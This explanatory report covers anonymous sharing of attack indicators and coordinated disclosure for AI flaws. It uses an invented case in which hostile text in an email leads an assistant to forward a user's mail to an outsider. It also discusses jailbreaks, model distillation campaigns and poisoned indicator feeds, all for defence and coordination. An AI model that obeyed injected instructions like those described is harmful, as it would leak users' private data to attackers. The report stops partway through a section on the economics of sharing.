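# Anonymous sharing of attack indicators and disclosure timelines for AI vulnerabilities

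## What are attack indicators, AI vulnerabilities and disclosure windows?

People who defend computer systems share attack indicators and vulnerability reports with one another. An attack indicator is a trace of an attack that other organisations can search for in their own records, such as a network address, a pattern of account activity, a malicious file or a hostile prompt. A vulnerability report describes a weakness in a product, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Both practices come from conventional software security, and defenders now apply them to AI systems such as chatbots, coding agents and email assistants.

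An organisation that has been attacked may want to warn others without attribution, meaning without being named as the source. Someone who finds a flaw and reports it privately to the company that can fix it has to decide how long to wait before publishing it. That period is called the disclosure window.

### Indicators and methods

The most common indicators are exact values. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) lists internet addresses, domain names and the cryptographic hashes of malicious files. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. Identical files give the same hash, and changing a single character gives a different one. A defender loads the hash into a firewall or antivirus product, which blocks any file that matches. This takes little expertise, so a small manufacturer with only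 basic security can do it. A defender can also search old logs for the same indicators and discover a break-in from months ago.

Because a hash matches only one exact file, an attacker who recompiles a malicious program gets a new hash with almost no effort. Moving to a new server takes somewhat more effort, and changing the whole way of working (how to get in, how to move from one machine to the next) takes a great deal. Security people call this ranking the "pyramid of pain", after the pain each change causes the attacker. A description of the attacker's method therefore stays useful far longer than a hash, but it takes an analyst hard work to produce and is much harder to match automatically. In January 2023 AlienVault, an open exchange for threat information, held about 5.5 million file hashes of one common type and 631 entries for groups of attackers' methods. Paine and colleagues class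 methods as indicators too, but for questions of sharing it is better to treat methods separately from indicators such as hashes, because a recipient can use a hash within minutes and may need weeks to act on a method.

Indicators can go stale quickly. *Can IOCs Impose Cost?* (Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues, 2025) compared two leading commercial feeds with a year of traffic records from government networks. Among the indicators that matched any traffic, 81% pointed to resources that attackers had apparently stopped using by the time customers received the indicator. Government networks mostly attract state-backed spies, so the figure may differ for ordinary crime. Still, it suggests that a delay of weeks, for legal review or for removing names, can leave an indicator useful only as a record of past attacks.

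Some indicators for AI systems take the same form as older ones. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) give the hashes of malicious model files on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models, and the names of the repositories that hosted them. They also point to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Exact matching works less well for hostile prompts, because an attacker can reword a prompt even more easily than recompile a program. Matching by similarity might help. Krawczyk and colleagues review several such methods for model files and datasets, but they leave the design and testing of indicators made for AI to future work.

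Indicators usually carry a label that limits how far the recipient may share them. The standard labels come from the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Recipients may not pass on information marked RED. They may share AMBER information with people who need to know in their own organisation and its clients, while AMBER+STRICT excludes the clients. GREEN information may go to the wider community of defenders, but not through public channels, and CLEAR information has no sharing limit. A TLP label does not hide who supplied the information. Keeping the source anonymous requires a separate promise or a go-between, such as an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a membership body that collects and redistributes such warnings.

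### What can be wrong with a deployed AI system

The usual definition of a vulnerability, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, is a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, written or unwritten. The main public catalogue uses a narrower definition, an exploitable weakness that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice is plainly a problem, but it can fall outside the narrower definition because it may not have leaked data or crashed a server. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed the word "flaw" for unexpected model behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. This report uses "AI flaw" slightly more broadly, for any behaviour of an AI system that breaks its safety or security requirements, whether or not it counts as a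 vulnerability.

Some AI flaws are ordinary software bugs in the code around the model. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) mentions a buffer overflow, a type of memory error, in the machine-learning library TensorFlow. Existing procedures handle these bugs well. The library's maintainers correct the code, and users install the new version.

Prompt injection affects products that read outside material, such as web pages, incoming email or shared documents. An attacker places hostile instructions in that material, and the model follows them as though they came from the user. The user has done nothing wrong and may never see the text. The product's maker can restrict what the model reads and what it may do without asking, but only the model's developer can train it to resist such instructions.

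A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, and the person typing it is usually the attacker. The weakness lies in the trained model, so there may be no faulty line of code to correct. The model's developer can retrain it or change its safeguards, and a business that builds on the model can add its own filters. It is harder to tell whether these changes fix the problem than it is for a memory error.

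These categories overlap in practice. When an email assistant leaks messages after a prompt injection, the flaw is partly in the model, which followed an outsider's instructions, and partly in the product, which let the model do too much. If different companies built the model and the product, each can reasonably blame the other.

### From discovery to publication

In an invented case, Mara Lind, an independent researcher, is testing an email assistant from a company called Tarn when she discovers that text in an incoming message can make the assistant send the user's other mail to an outsider. Lind is the finder, the person who discovers a flaw and reports it. (CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* separates the finder from the reporter, but they are often the same person.) Tarn is the vendor, the organisation able to change the affected system. A developer that hosts a model as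 a service is also a vendor, even though it ships no software.

Lind sends Tarn a private report that describes the behaviour, the conditions under which it occurs and the likely harm. She proposes publishing in 90 days, a common convention. Tarn's first job is to acknowledge the report. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) gives two to three business days as an example timeframe for this. It comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and security agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain.

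Next, Tarn's engineers reproduce the behaviour and decide how urgent it is. They notice that part of the problem comes from the model, which Tarn rents from another company. Two rival assistants use the same model. Lind does not know whom to contact at the other three companies, so she brings in a coordinator, a third party that passes reports between finders and vendors and helps to settle the timing. CERT/CC and national response teams do this work. The coordinator asks everyone who knows of the flaw to keep it private until one agreed date, an arrangement called an embargo.

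Tarn then changes its product so that the assistant cannot send mail without the user's approval. Spring and colleagues would call this a mitigation because it reduces the harm but leaves the underlying weakness in place. CISA recommends letting the finder check the change before release, which is sensible because Lind knows best how she got in.

On the agreed date Tarn, Lind and the coordinator publish their advisories. Tarn's includes a CVE, a public identifier for one known vulnerability, from a programme led by the US non-profit MITRE. Spring and colleagues point out that people usually take "known" vulnerabilities in US government patching rules to mean those in the national database, which requires a CVE for every entry. A flaw without a CVE can therefore be left out when large organisations decide what to repair. For installed software, customers must still apply the fix after publication.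 The time between a fix being released and users having it installed is the patch gap.

Lind and Tarn have followed coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after the vendor has had time to act. In full disclosure, as CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* describes it, the finder releases all the details at the outset, typically with a working demonstration, and the vendor may learn of the flaw at the same moment as everyone else. Its supporters believe that users can then protect themselves and demand action. In non-disclosure, nobody publishes the flaw, and sometimes the finder does not report it to the vendor either. Vendors may prefer this to avoid bad press, and some finders hope that attackers will never notice the flaw. It is difficult to check whether that hope is justified because, as CERT/CC observes, these flaws are hidden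 by definition. Between these approaches, a vendor can tell only its own customers, or a finder can publish enough for users to defend themselves and hold back the technical detail.

### Where AI strains the sequence

Reproducing a reported flaw is the first step that becomes harder, because a model's behaviour is probabilistic, so the same input can give a different output on the next attempt. Cattell and colleagues note that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states, and that some errors are expected. An easy, repeatable way around a spam filter is worth reporting, while one spam message that gets through barely is.

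Suppose Lind's attack works on 3% of independent attempts. If Tarn's engineers try it ten times, there is about a 74% chance (0.97¹⁰) that they see nothing, and they may well close the case as unreproducible. Confirming a repair takes even more attempts. If the attack still worked 3% of the time, the chance of seeing only failures would not drop below 5% until the 99th attempt. A useful report on an AI flaw therefore gives a success rate and the number of attempts behind it.

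The number of affected vendors is also harder to determine. An attack on one company's model often works on other companies' models, even when they share no code; Krawczyk and colleagues list attacks that rely on similarities between models as a separate class. A rough parallel in conventional security is a flaw in a communications protocol, which affects every product that implements the protocol, but the finder can look up which products those are. With a jailbreak, she may have to test each model or else notify vendors who turn out to be unaffected. Each vendor she notifies adds a party to the embargo, and CERT/CC warns that leaks become more likely as embargoes involve more parties and last longer.

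The vendor of a hosted service can change it at any time without users noticing. This lets the vendor protect every user at once, with no patch gap. But Cattell and colleagues point out that users cannot see which version they are using, and that a flaw can no longer be reproduced after it is repaired. If Lind kept poor records, she may be unable to show that the flaw ever existed. If the attack simply stops working, she cannot tell whether the vendor repaired the flaw deliberately or an unrelated update happened to block the attack. CVEs for hosted services are rare, so there may be no public record either.

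### When an indicator gives away a flaw

Suppose that halfway through Lind's 90 days, one of Tarn's customers finds a hostile email in its logs. Somebody else has discovered the same flaw and is using it. The customer wants to warn its peers but, reasonably, does not want to be named.

A warning that consisted of the attacker's network address would reveal little about how the attack works. The hash of a malicious file is similarly safe, since nobody can rebuild the file from it. But the text of the hostile email is the attack itself, so anyone who receives it can try it on Tarn's assistant and then on rivals' assistants. Removing the customer's name doesn't prevent this. Sharing only a hash of the text would keep the attack private, but it would catch only exact copies, not reworded versions. Even a vague alert carries some risk. CERT/CC's *Intentional or Accidental Leaks* warns that knowing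 a flaw exists in a certain component can be enough for a determined party to find it.

A similar case arose in conventional security in 2007. The security company TippingPoint bought unpublished flaws from researchers and sent its customers filters to detect attacks that exploited them, before the makers of the affected products had announced anything. According to Dark Reading's *Black Hat*, another firm, Errata Security, showed that an attacker could work out the flaw from a filter, and had also found at least two hacking groups that had already written attacks this way. TippingPoint temporarily withdrew the filters, protected them better and let customers choose whether to receive them, but maintained that early protection was worth the risk.

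The programme still runs under a different owner, and Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* still permits it to send filters to customers at the same time as it first notifies the vendor. That risk is defensible when a filter is hard to decode and the recipients are paying customers under contract, but less defensible when the indicator is a plain-English paragraph that works as soon as someone pastes it in.

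## How is attack information about AI systems shared without naming its source?

Suppose the Tarn customer with the hostile email in its logs is a regional insurer. Its warning could identify any of the following: the organisation reporting the attack, the victim, the suspected attacker, and the product or model attacked. Here the insurer is both reporter and victim, but a security firm that found the email while working for a client would be only the reporter.

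A warning can name some of these parties and leave out others. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI publicly accused six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). They also named the models as variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The insurer, by contrast, would happily see the attacker exposed but does not want its clients to read that an outsider got at their mail.

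### Who learns which name

The insurer can write directly to security teams it knows at other companies. It can also send the warning to a trusted intermediary, such as an ISAC or a government agency, which removes names before passing it on. Or it can submit the warning anonymously, for example through a web form that needs no account and over a network that hides the insurer's IP address, so that even the form's operator does not know who sent it.

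| | Direct exchange | Intermediary that strips names | Fully anonymous submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting organisation | The recipient knows it | Only the intermediary knows it | Nobody knows it, unless the content gives it away |
| Victim | The recipient knows it if the victim is the reporter; otherwise the reporter decides | The intermediary usually knows it; recipients may learn the sector | Readers learn only what the submitter wrote |
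| Suspected attacker | The recipient learns any name the reporter is willing to give | The intermediary decides whether to pass the name on | Readers may see a name, but cannot ask for the evidence |
| Model attacked | The recipient usually learns it | The intermediary can tell the vendor and give others a general description | Readers learn only what the submitter wrote |

The reasons for withholding each name differ. The insurer may be wrong about the attacker, and a false accusation could do serious damage. Leaving out the model's name protects the vendor while it works on a repair, but recipients then cannot tell whether they are exposed. When the reporter is an AI developer, naming the model also nearly identifies the reporter.

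Full anonymity also prevents recipients from asking follow-up questions and leaves them little reason to trust the warning. Follow-up questions matter more for AI flaws than for malicious files, because a recipient may need to know how often the attack worked and under what settings.

### Cleaning a record

Threat-sharing systems commonly exchange records in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard machine-readable format. Each record is a bundle of linked objects. An insurer's bundle, for example, might contain an indicator object with the pattern to search for, a sighting object with when and where the pattern appeared, and an identity object with the insurer's name, sector and contact details.

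Besides deleting the identity object, the insurer has to remove every reference to it in other objects. Each object can carry a `created_by_ref` field, which identifies its creator. STIX makes this field optional, partly so that creators can stay anonymous. The sighting also has a field for the organisation that saw the attack, and a separate relationship object may link the attack to its target. Even a random identifier with no name attached becomes a pseudonym if the insurer uses it in every record, because anyone who works out the source of one record then knows the source of them all.

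An intermediary can hide the source of an indicator by reissuing it as a new object, with a new identifier and itself as the creator. STIX already requires a new object when someone other than the creator changes the content. The standard also recommends linking the new object to the original, but the intermediary should omit this link to keep the source anonymous.

A person, or at least a carefully designed program, needs to check free text and log extracts for identifying details. The technical header of an email lists the servers that handled it, often including the recipient's own, so the insurer would keep the attacker's sending address and cut the rest. The hostile text might greet an employee by name, and the assistant's reply is riskier still because it may quote the leaked mail. The insurer can replace such details with neutral placeholders. Attackers sometimes word a message slightly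 differently for each target, so an attacker who later obtains the shared copy could work out who reported it. It may therefore be safer to describe the trick than to reproduce the text.

Exact times and product names also narrow down the source. "14:07 on 12 March" could become "mid-March", and the name and version of Tarn's product could become "an email assistant that runs on a hosted model". A rough test is to count the organisations that fit what remains. If only four regional insurers use Tarn's assistant, a warning from "a regional insurer that uses Tarn" gives a reader a one-in-four chance of guessing the source. Dropping the sector might raise the number of possible sources to hundreds.

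But recipients need dates to know which logs to search, and the product's name to know whether they are at risk. The insurer can partly solve this by keeping a full version of the record for Tarn, which has to repair the product, and a trimmed version for everyone else.

The last step is to set a TLP label. STIX lets the sender mark each object separately, so the insurer could mark the attacker's address GREEN and keep the hostile text at AMBER. Under FIRST's rules, a recipient who wants to share more widely than the label allows must get permission from the source. An intermediary can relay that request, but if the submission was fully anonymous, the recipient has nobody to ask.

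### Comparing indicators without revealing them

Two organisations can sometimes check whether they have seen the same attack without showing each other their records. The simplest method is hashed matching. For example, an insurer shares the hashes of its indicators, and a hospital hashes the entries in its own logs and looks for matches.

Hashing protects a long, unpredictable file well but an internet address badly, because the older type of address, still in wide use, has only 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible values. One modern graphics card can hash them all in seconds, and anyone who does this can read the insurer's list of addresses. Mixing a secret key into each hash stops outsiders, but every member that does its own matching needs the key and could use it to read the list in the same way.

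A prompt is much harder to guess but also harder to match, because even a small change in wording gives an unrelated hash. Converting the text to lowercase and removing extra spaces before hashing helps only with trivial edits.

Hashing overlapping fragments works somewhat better. A 60-word prompt contains 56 runs of five consecutive words. Changing one word affects at most five of those runs, so at least 51 still match. An attacker can still defeat this by rewriting every sentence or translating the prompt. The hashes can also reveal the prompt's text. Someone who guesses one run, perhaps because it is a stock phrase, can find the next by trying every word in a large dictionary, which takes a computer almost no time. Repeating this could recover the whole prompt. Embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, work better when a prompt is reworded, but other people can often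 reconstruct much of a short text from its embedding.

Private set intersection is a stronger way to compare exact values. In one common version, both sides turn each entry x into an element H(x) of a mathematical group. Raising an element to a power is easy in this group, but working out which power was used is infeasible. The insurer picks a secret power a and the hospital picks a secret power b.

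1. The hospital sends H(y)ᵇ for each entry y in its logs.
2. The insurer raises each of these to the power a and returns the results, H(y)ᵃᵇ, in the same order. It also sends H(x)ᵃ for each of its own indicators x.
3. The hospital raises the insurer's values to the power b, which gives H(x)ᵃᵇ, and looks for equal results.

The two sides can apply their powers in either order, so the results agree when x and y are the same entry. The hospital learns which of its entries are on the insurer's list and how long that list is, but cannot read the other entries. The insurer learns only how many entries the hospital sent. Hashing every possible address no longer works, because the hospital does not know the insurer's secret power. The hospital could still cheat by sending every possible address as though it came from its logs, so the insurer has to cap the number of entries.

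This hides the data, but the hospital still knows it is dealing with the insurer. To stay unnamed, the insurer would need an intermediary to run the exchange. This form of the method also finds only identical entries, so it misses reworded prompts.

### Channels run by CISA and MITRE

The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing service (AIS) is a mostly automated intermediary. As CISA explains in *How to share Cyber Threat Information through AIS*, each participant runs a client program, which it can build or buy. The client sends STIX records to CISA's server over TAXII, a protocol for exchanging such records, and the server distributes them to other participants. CISA does not reveal who submitted a record unless the submitter has expressly agreed, but it can presumably identify submitters itself because it runs the server. Organisations without a client can use a web form.

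AIS suits addresses and file hashes because a firewall can act on them without human help. It is less suited to hostile prompts, which need explanation and are risky to distribute automatically. If a recipient uses an AI agent to process the feed, the agent could follow the hostile instructions.

CISA also works with companies and foreign partners through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), which can handle longer accounts. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) contains a checklist for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The information requested includes the hostile prompt and the model's response, the model's name and version, the victim or type of victim, the number of users affected, and the attacker's identity if known, with a level of confidence. Reporting is voluntary, and CISA accepts incomplete reports. It then checks and anonymises the information,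 adds context and shares it within the limits of its TLP label. CISA directs people to submit working demonstrations that are not yet public through its vulnerability reporting form instead of by email.

The checklist covers many of the details the insurer would have removed. That makes sense if CISA removes them instead, since analysts can do more with a full account, but the insurer then has to trust CISA with everything. The playbook also excludes AI safety topics, such as risks to life, health or property, so it clearly covers a prompt injection that leaks email but may not cover a jailbreak that produces dangerous medical advice. Legal protection is narrower still, because it covers only information that meets a statutory definition.

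MITRE (2024) launched its AI Incident Sharing initiative in October 2024 after working with more than 15 companies. Anyone can report an attack or accident through a public website. Trusted contributors receive anonymised data about the incidents, and MITRE considers each organisation that submits an incident for membership of this group. This gives organisations a reason to contribute, but those that want to join must identify themselves to MITRE.

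The companies that worked with MITRE were mostly security firms and companies that use AI, including JPMorgan Chase, HCA Healthcare and CrowdStrike. Microsoft took part, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not listed. The initiative is therefore probably more useful to the insurer for finding peers than to a model developer for comparing jailbreaks with rivals.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The leading American developers have a channel of their own. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit with six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all of them signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the most advanced AI systems. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives three categories:

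- vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning (tampering with the material a model learns from);
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, including information about suspected attackers and technical indicators;
- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

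The last category goes well beyond attack information, since a developer could report what its own model can do before anyone has misused it.

Members may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, monitoring for misuse, finding weaknesses in a member's own systems, improving safeguards, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, developing models more safely, safety research, and writing internal safety policies. For example, a member could use another member's jailbreak report to create training examples that fix the same weakness in its own model.

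The Frontier Model Forum described the first year's results in February 2026, in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. In May, the Forum added that the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms. It did not say how many reports members had shared or give an example of an attack that a warning had stopped, so outsiders can tell that members use the channel but not how much it helps.

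The Forum's public documents do not show whether members learn which firm supplied a piece of information. The Forum promises a "secure, confidential exchange" that protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law, but members could keep information from outsiders and still tell one another where it came from. In at least some early briefings the source was obvious, because they covered jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and threat reports from OpenAI. Anonymity would be weak anyway with only six members. A report of an attack on Gemini would suggest Google as the source, although another member could have found the attack by testing the public model.

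In 2026 some members also began using the channel against unauthorised copying. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses "adversarial" for copying that often involves covert access and breaches of the developer's terms. In April Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts. The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), a fuller version of the Bloomberg story, reported that OpenAI confirmed its involvement, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

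Pooling information is a sensible response to this kind of activity because, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI, some companies deliberately spread their requests across several providers and platforms so that no single one can detect them. The signs can be faint even within one company. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which may not look unusual for a busy customer. The useful indicator is a pattern across accounts, but it is easy to misread because, as the Forum acknowledges, people also use each of the common copying methods for harmless purposes. A shared list of suspicious accounts could therefore lead several companies to block the same innocent customer.

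Anthropic published its accusation under its own name, and OpenAI did the same when it described another campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. OpenAI's account came out on 30 September, about twelve weeks after the earliest activity it had observed. By then the operators may well have abandoned many of their accounts and addresses. Companies can share such details much sooner through a private channel.

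Copying fits less clearly under an agreement about safety. The Forum argues that a copied model can keep dangerous abilities while losing the original's safeguards. That is a real concern, but the companies also have a strong commercial motive. US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in annual profit, according to an unnamed person cited by The Star. Exchanging information to protect revenue is legally riskier for competitors than exchanging jailbreaks. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director asked for clearer guidance on what firms may share under antitrust and export control law, and said that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

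### The proposed AI-ISAC

A US information sharing and analysis centre for AI (AI-ISAC) could connect AI developers with the businesses and infrastructure operators that use their models. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one and gave the task jointly to Homeland Security, the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that it would be the first ISAC for a technology; existing ones serve sectors such as finance, water and healthcare.

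The plan was still at an early stage in February 2026. In Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, called it "a pre-decisional memo" with several options still open, and knew of no timeline. He said the government did not want to duplicate what private companies already had. In June Meserole, who runs one of the existing channels and so has a stake in the answer, told Congress that building on existing relationships would be faster and more effective than setting up new institutions. He is probably right about speed, but the Forum was still piloting its channel among its six members, and the insurer could not have joined it.

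The White House has since focused its public effort on other bodies. In July, Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported a plan to bring AI developers and providers of essential services together to share information on vulnerabilities. In October, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", which will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups, according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). A month later, Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported that public discussions of the task force had left out CISA, which runs both AIS and the JCDC.

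THE Journal's *U.S. AI Task Force Tackles Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026) reports that at the end of November the task force was still considering how developers and infrastructure providers should share information about incidents. There was no sign by early December that the AI-ISAC had launched, and it is unclear whether the task force will take over the plan or replace it.

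## What is gained and lost when the source is withheld?

Some organisations will share a warning only if nobody learns that it came from them, but a warning without a source is harder to check. Whether anonymity is worthwhile depends largely on what the organisation would have done if it had to give its name. If the regional insurer would have reported the hostile email anyway, anonymity only takes information away from the recipients, but if it would have kept quiet, even a vague warning is a gain. If an unsigned report were half as useful as a signed one on average, a scheme that promises anonymity would be an improvement only if it more than doubled the number of reports.

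### Reasons to stay anonymous

The insurer has many reasons to stay anonymous. Clients whose mail leaked might sue, and a signed warning is evidence of what the insurer knew and when. A regulator might ask why an AI assistant could read client correspondence. Rival insurers could show the warning to potential customers, and the managers may be embarrassed. An attacker who learns that the insurer noticed the email could retaliate or change methods against it. The insurer also depends on Tarn, which may object to a customer telling others that its product leaks.

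AI developers have similar worries. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing soon loses its value when participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. It adds that companies will rationally share less if taking part can trigger a formal duty to report an incident. This incentive is real, though the Forum represents companies that would benefit from protection against these consequences.

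*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) cites a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC. The figures do not show how many of the companies that notified nobody would have reported anonymously.

Anonymity protects a source only against harm that comes from being named. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes two cases from 2003 in which the harm came from the content, so removing the supplier's name would have done little good. A security company called NGSS cut its ties with CERT/CC, claiming that the coordinator had passed NGSS's vulnerability reports to potential competitors. Separately, a hacker intercepted CERT/CC documents about a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software and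 posted the details to a public mailing list.

### Guessing the source in a small group

Suppose six AI developers share warnings anonymously. If a recipient assumes the other five are equally likely to have written the latest warning, it has a 20% chance of guessing the source. But if the warning describes an attack on a feature that lets an assistant make purchases, and only two of the five offer that feature, the chance rises to 50%.

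Any further hint makes one of those two companies the more likely source. If one usually reports three times as many attacks as the other, the chance that it wrote this warning rises to 75%.

A large group gives its members less anonymity than its size suggests if a few of them do most of the reporting. CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing service had 105 participants in 2024, but one private company supplied 89% of the indicators in that year's public collection, according to the Department of Homeland Security inspector general's audit, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). Anyone who knew which company it was could name it as the source of a randomly chosen indicator from that collection and be right 89% of the time.

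Even a correct guess would identify only the company, a security platform that passes on its customers' data, and not the customer the data came from. An organisation with a strong need for anonymity may therefore be safer reporting through a large supplier like this one than joining the service directly.

### Questions and track records

Recipients cannot question a source they cannot identify. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) sought feedback on Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) from three federal and five non-federal participants, and those interviewed generally found that most indicators lacked the context needed to act on them. The intelligence community's inspector general had also complained that much of the information did not include why an indicator was bad or whether it was still relevant.

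The auditors blamed restricted data fields, too few staff and participants who left out agreed markings. Anonymity was not the main cause, but it prevents recipients from calling the source to fill in an incomplete record, so they have to either ignore the record or risk acting on it.

The best remedy is an intermediary that knows the source and relays questions between the source and the recipients. It should rewrite the answers because distinctive phrasing could identify the source, as could a reply sent at an odd hour. Most questions about a hostile prompt are predictable, so a good submission form includes them, which helps even if the submitter never returns.

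Recipients also lose the ability to give more weight to reliable sources. A bank's experienced security team and a careless newcomer look the same when their names are withheld. A stable pseudonym partly restores this ability. If 45 of the last 50 indicators from "Source 17" proved hostile, a recipient can reasonably act on the next one sooner than on one from a source with no track record.

If a source keeps the same pseudonym, clues to its identity add up across reports. In the group of six, a report about the purchasing feature narrows Source 17 to two companies. If a later report mentions a feature that only one of the two offers, the recipient can identify that company as the source of every report under the pseudonym. The intermediary can limit this by issuing a new pseudonym every few months and carrying over only a rough rating, such as "usually reliable". Sources should not be able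 to change pseudonyms themselves, because a bad source would do so to escape its record.

An intermediary can also vouch for the information. Since March 2022 CISA has been able to attach an opinion score to indicators in AIS, based on whether its other sources corroborate them. Participants can filter out indicators that score too low. This works reasonably well for a malicious server that several organisations have seen. But a new jailbreak may have nothing to corroborate it, so a low score could mean only that the attack is new. For AI flaws, an intermediary could do better by trying the prompt on a test account, with the vendor's permission, and reporting how often it worked.

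Removing the source's sector can also lead recipients to ignore a warning. CISA officials told the inspector general's staff for the 2025 audit that the difficulty of sorting indicators by sector bothered participants more than the number of indicators did. Some participants avoided uncategorised data altogether. Omitting the word "insurance" from the insurer's warning makes the insurer harder to identify, but it also makes other insurers more likely to skip the warning.

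### Copies that look like confirmation

Suppose a recipient believes, before anyone reports an indicator, that it has a 20% chance of being hostile, or odds of 1 to 4. If organisations are four times as likely to report a hostile indicator as a harmless one, each independent report multiplies those odds by four.

| Independent reports | Odds of being hostile | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
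| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

But suppose the insurer wrote the only report, and an ISAC, a government agency and a security company each passed it on under its own name. The recipient sees three reports and arrives at 94%, when the right answer is still 50% because the two extra copies contain no new evidence. If the recipient automatically blocks anything above 90%, it will block based on a single report, and in cases like this it will be wrong half the time.

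Repetition on this scale is normal in public records of AI failures. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a March 2026 count showing that the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, held 5,499 reports of 1,366 distinct incidents, or about four reports per incident. Readers can see the repetition there because the database groups reports by incident, but a recipient of anonymous records usually can't, especially if each intermediary has removed the link to the original to protect the source.

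An intermediary that knows the sources can add a count, such as "three reports from three organisations", without naming any of them. The first intermediary to receive a report could attach a random tag, and the others could keep that tag when they pass the report on, so that two records with the same tag count as one. Each report needs a new tag, because a reused tag would become a pseudonym for the source.

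Reports from separate organisations are not necessarily independent. Three companies may have copied the same address from one commercial feed, or may all use a detection product that makes the same mistake. It therefore helps if each organisation states whether it saw the attack itself or heard about it from someone else.

### Planted indicators

Attackers can poison a sharing system by submitting false indicators. They might report the address of a legitimate payment service, hoping that hundreds of companies will block it, or submit so much harmless material that analysts stop paying attention. With AI systems, they could submit ordinary customer requests as hostile prompts, and a developer that trained its filters on these would block its own customers. Full anonymity makes this easier because one person can submit the same false indicator under three invented names and raise the confidence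 of the recipient in the example above to 94%.

Accidental errors have already had similar effects. In the 2022 DHS report, private companies said AIS's public feed had flagged items later recognised as harmless, and federal officials described unconfirmed malware indicators that set off false alerts in security tools. The report did not attribute any of these errors to sabotage, but a planted indicator could have reached participants by the same route. CISA responded by improving its allow list of known-good items that the system should never distribute as threats.

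An allow list works for well-known addresses and files, but it is much less useful for prompts, because nobody can list every harmless thing a customer might type. Before switching on a new filter, a developer can instead run it on a large sample of ordinary requests and see how many it blocks. Recipients can also treat an indicator with a single source as a reason to investigate, and automatically block only those with better support.

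The strongest protection is for the intermediary to verify each submitter's identity before promising to hide its name. The intermediary can then be sure that three apparent sources are three real organisations. If one turns out to be dishonest, the intermediary can find and withdraw everything that organisation submitted. Neither is possible when submissions are fully anonymous.

### Free-riding and the economics of sharing

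Members of a sharing group can also take warnings from others without contributing any. Naming contributors discourages this a little, since a company that never contributes will look bad, but anonymity removes that pressure.

Gordon and colleagues modelled the problem with two companies that each choose how much to spend on security, *x*, and what fraction of the resulting knowledge to share, *θ*. A company's chance of a breach, *P*, falls as it spends more and as it receives more knowledge from its partner, with diminishing returns in both cases. Each company minimises its expected loss from a breach plus its security spending, *P* × *L* + *x*, where *L* is the loss if a breach happens.

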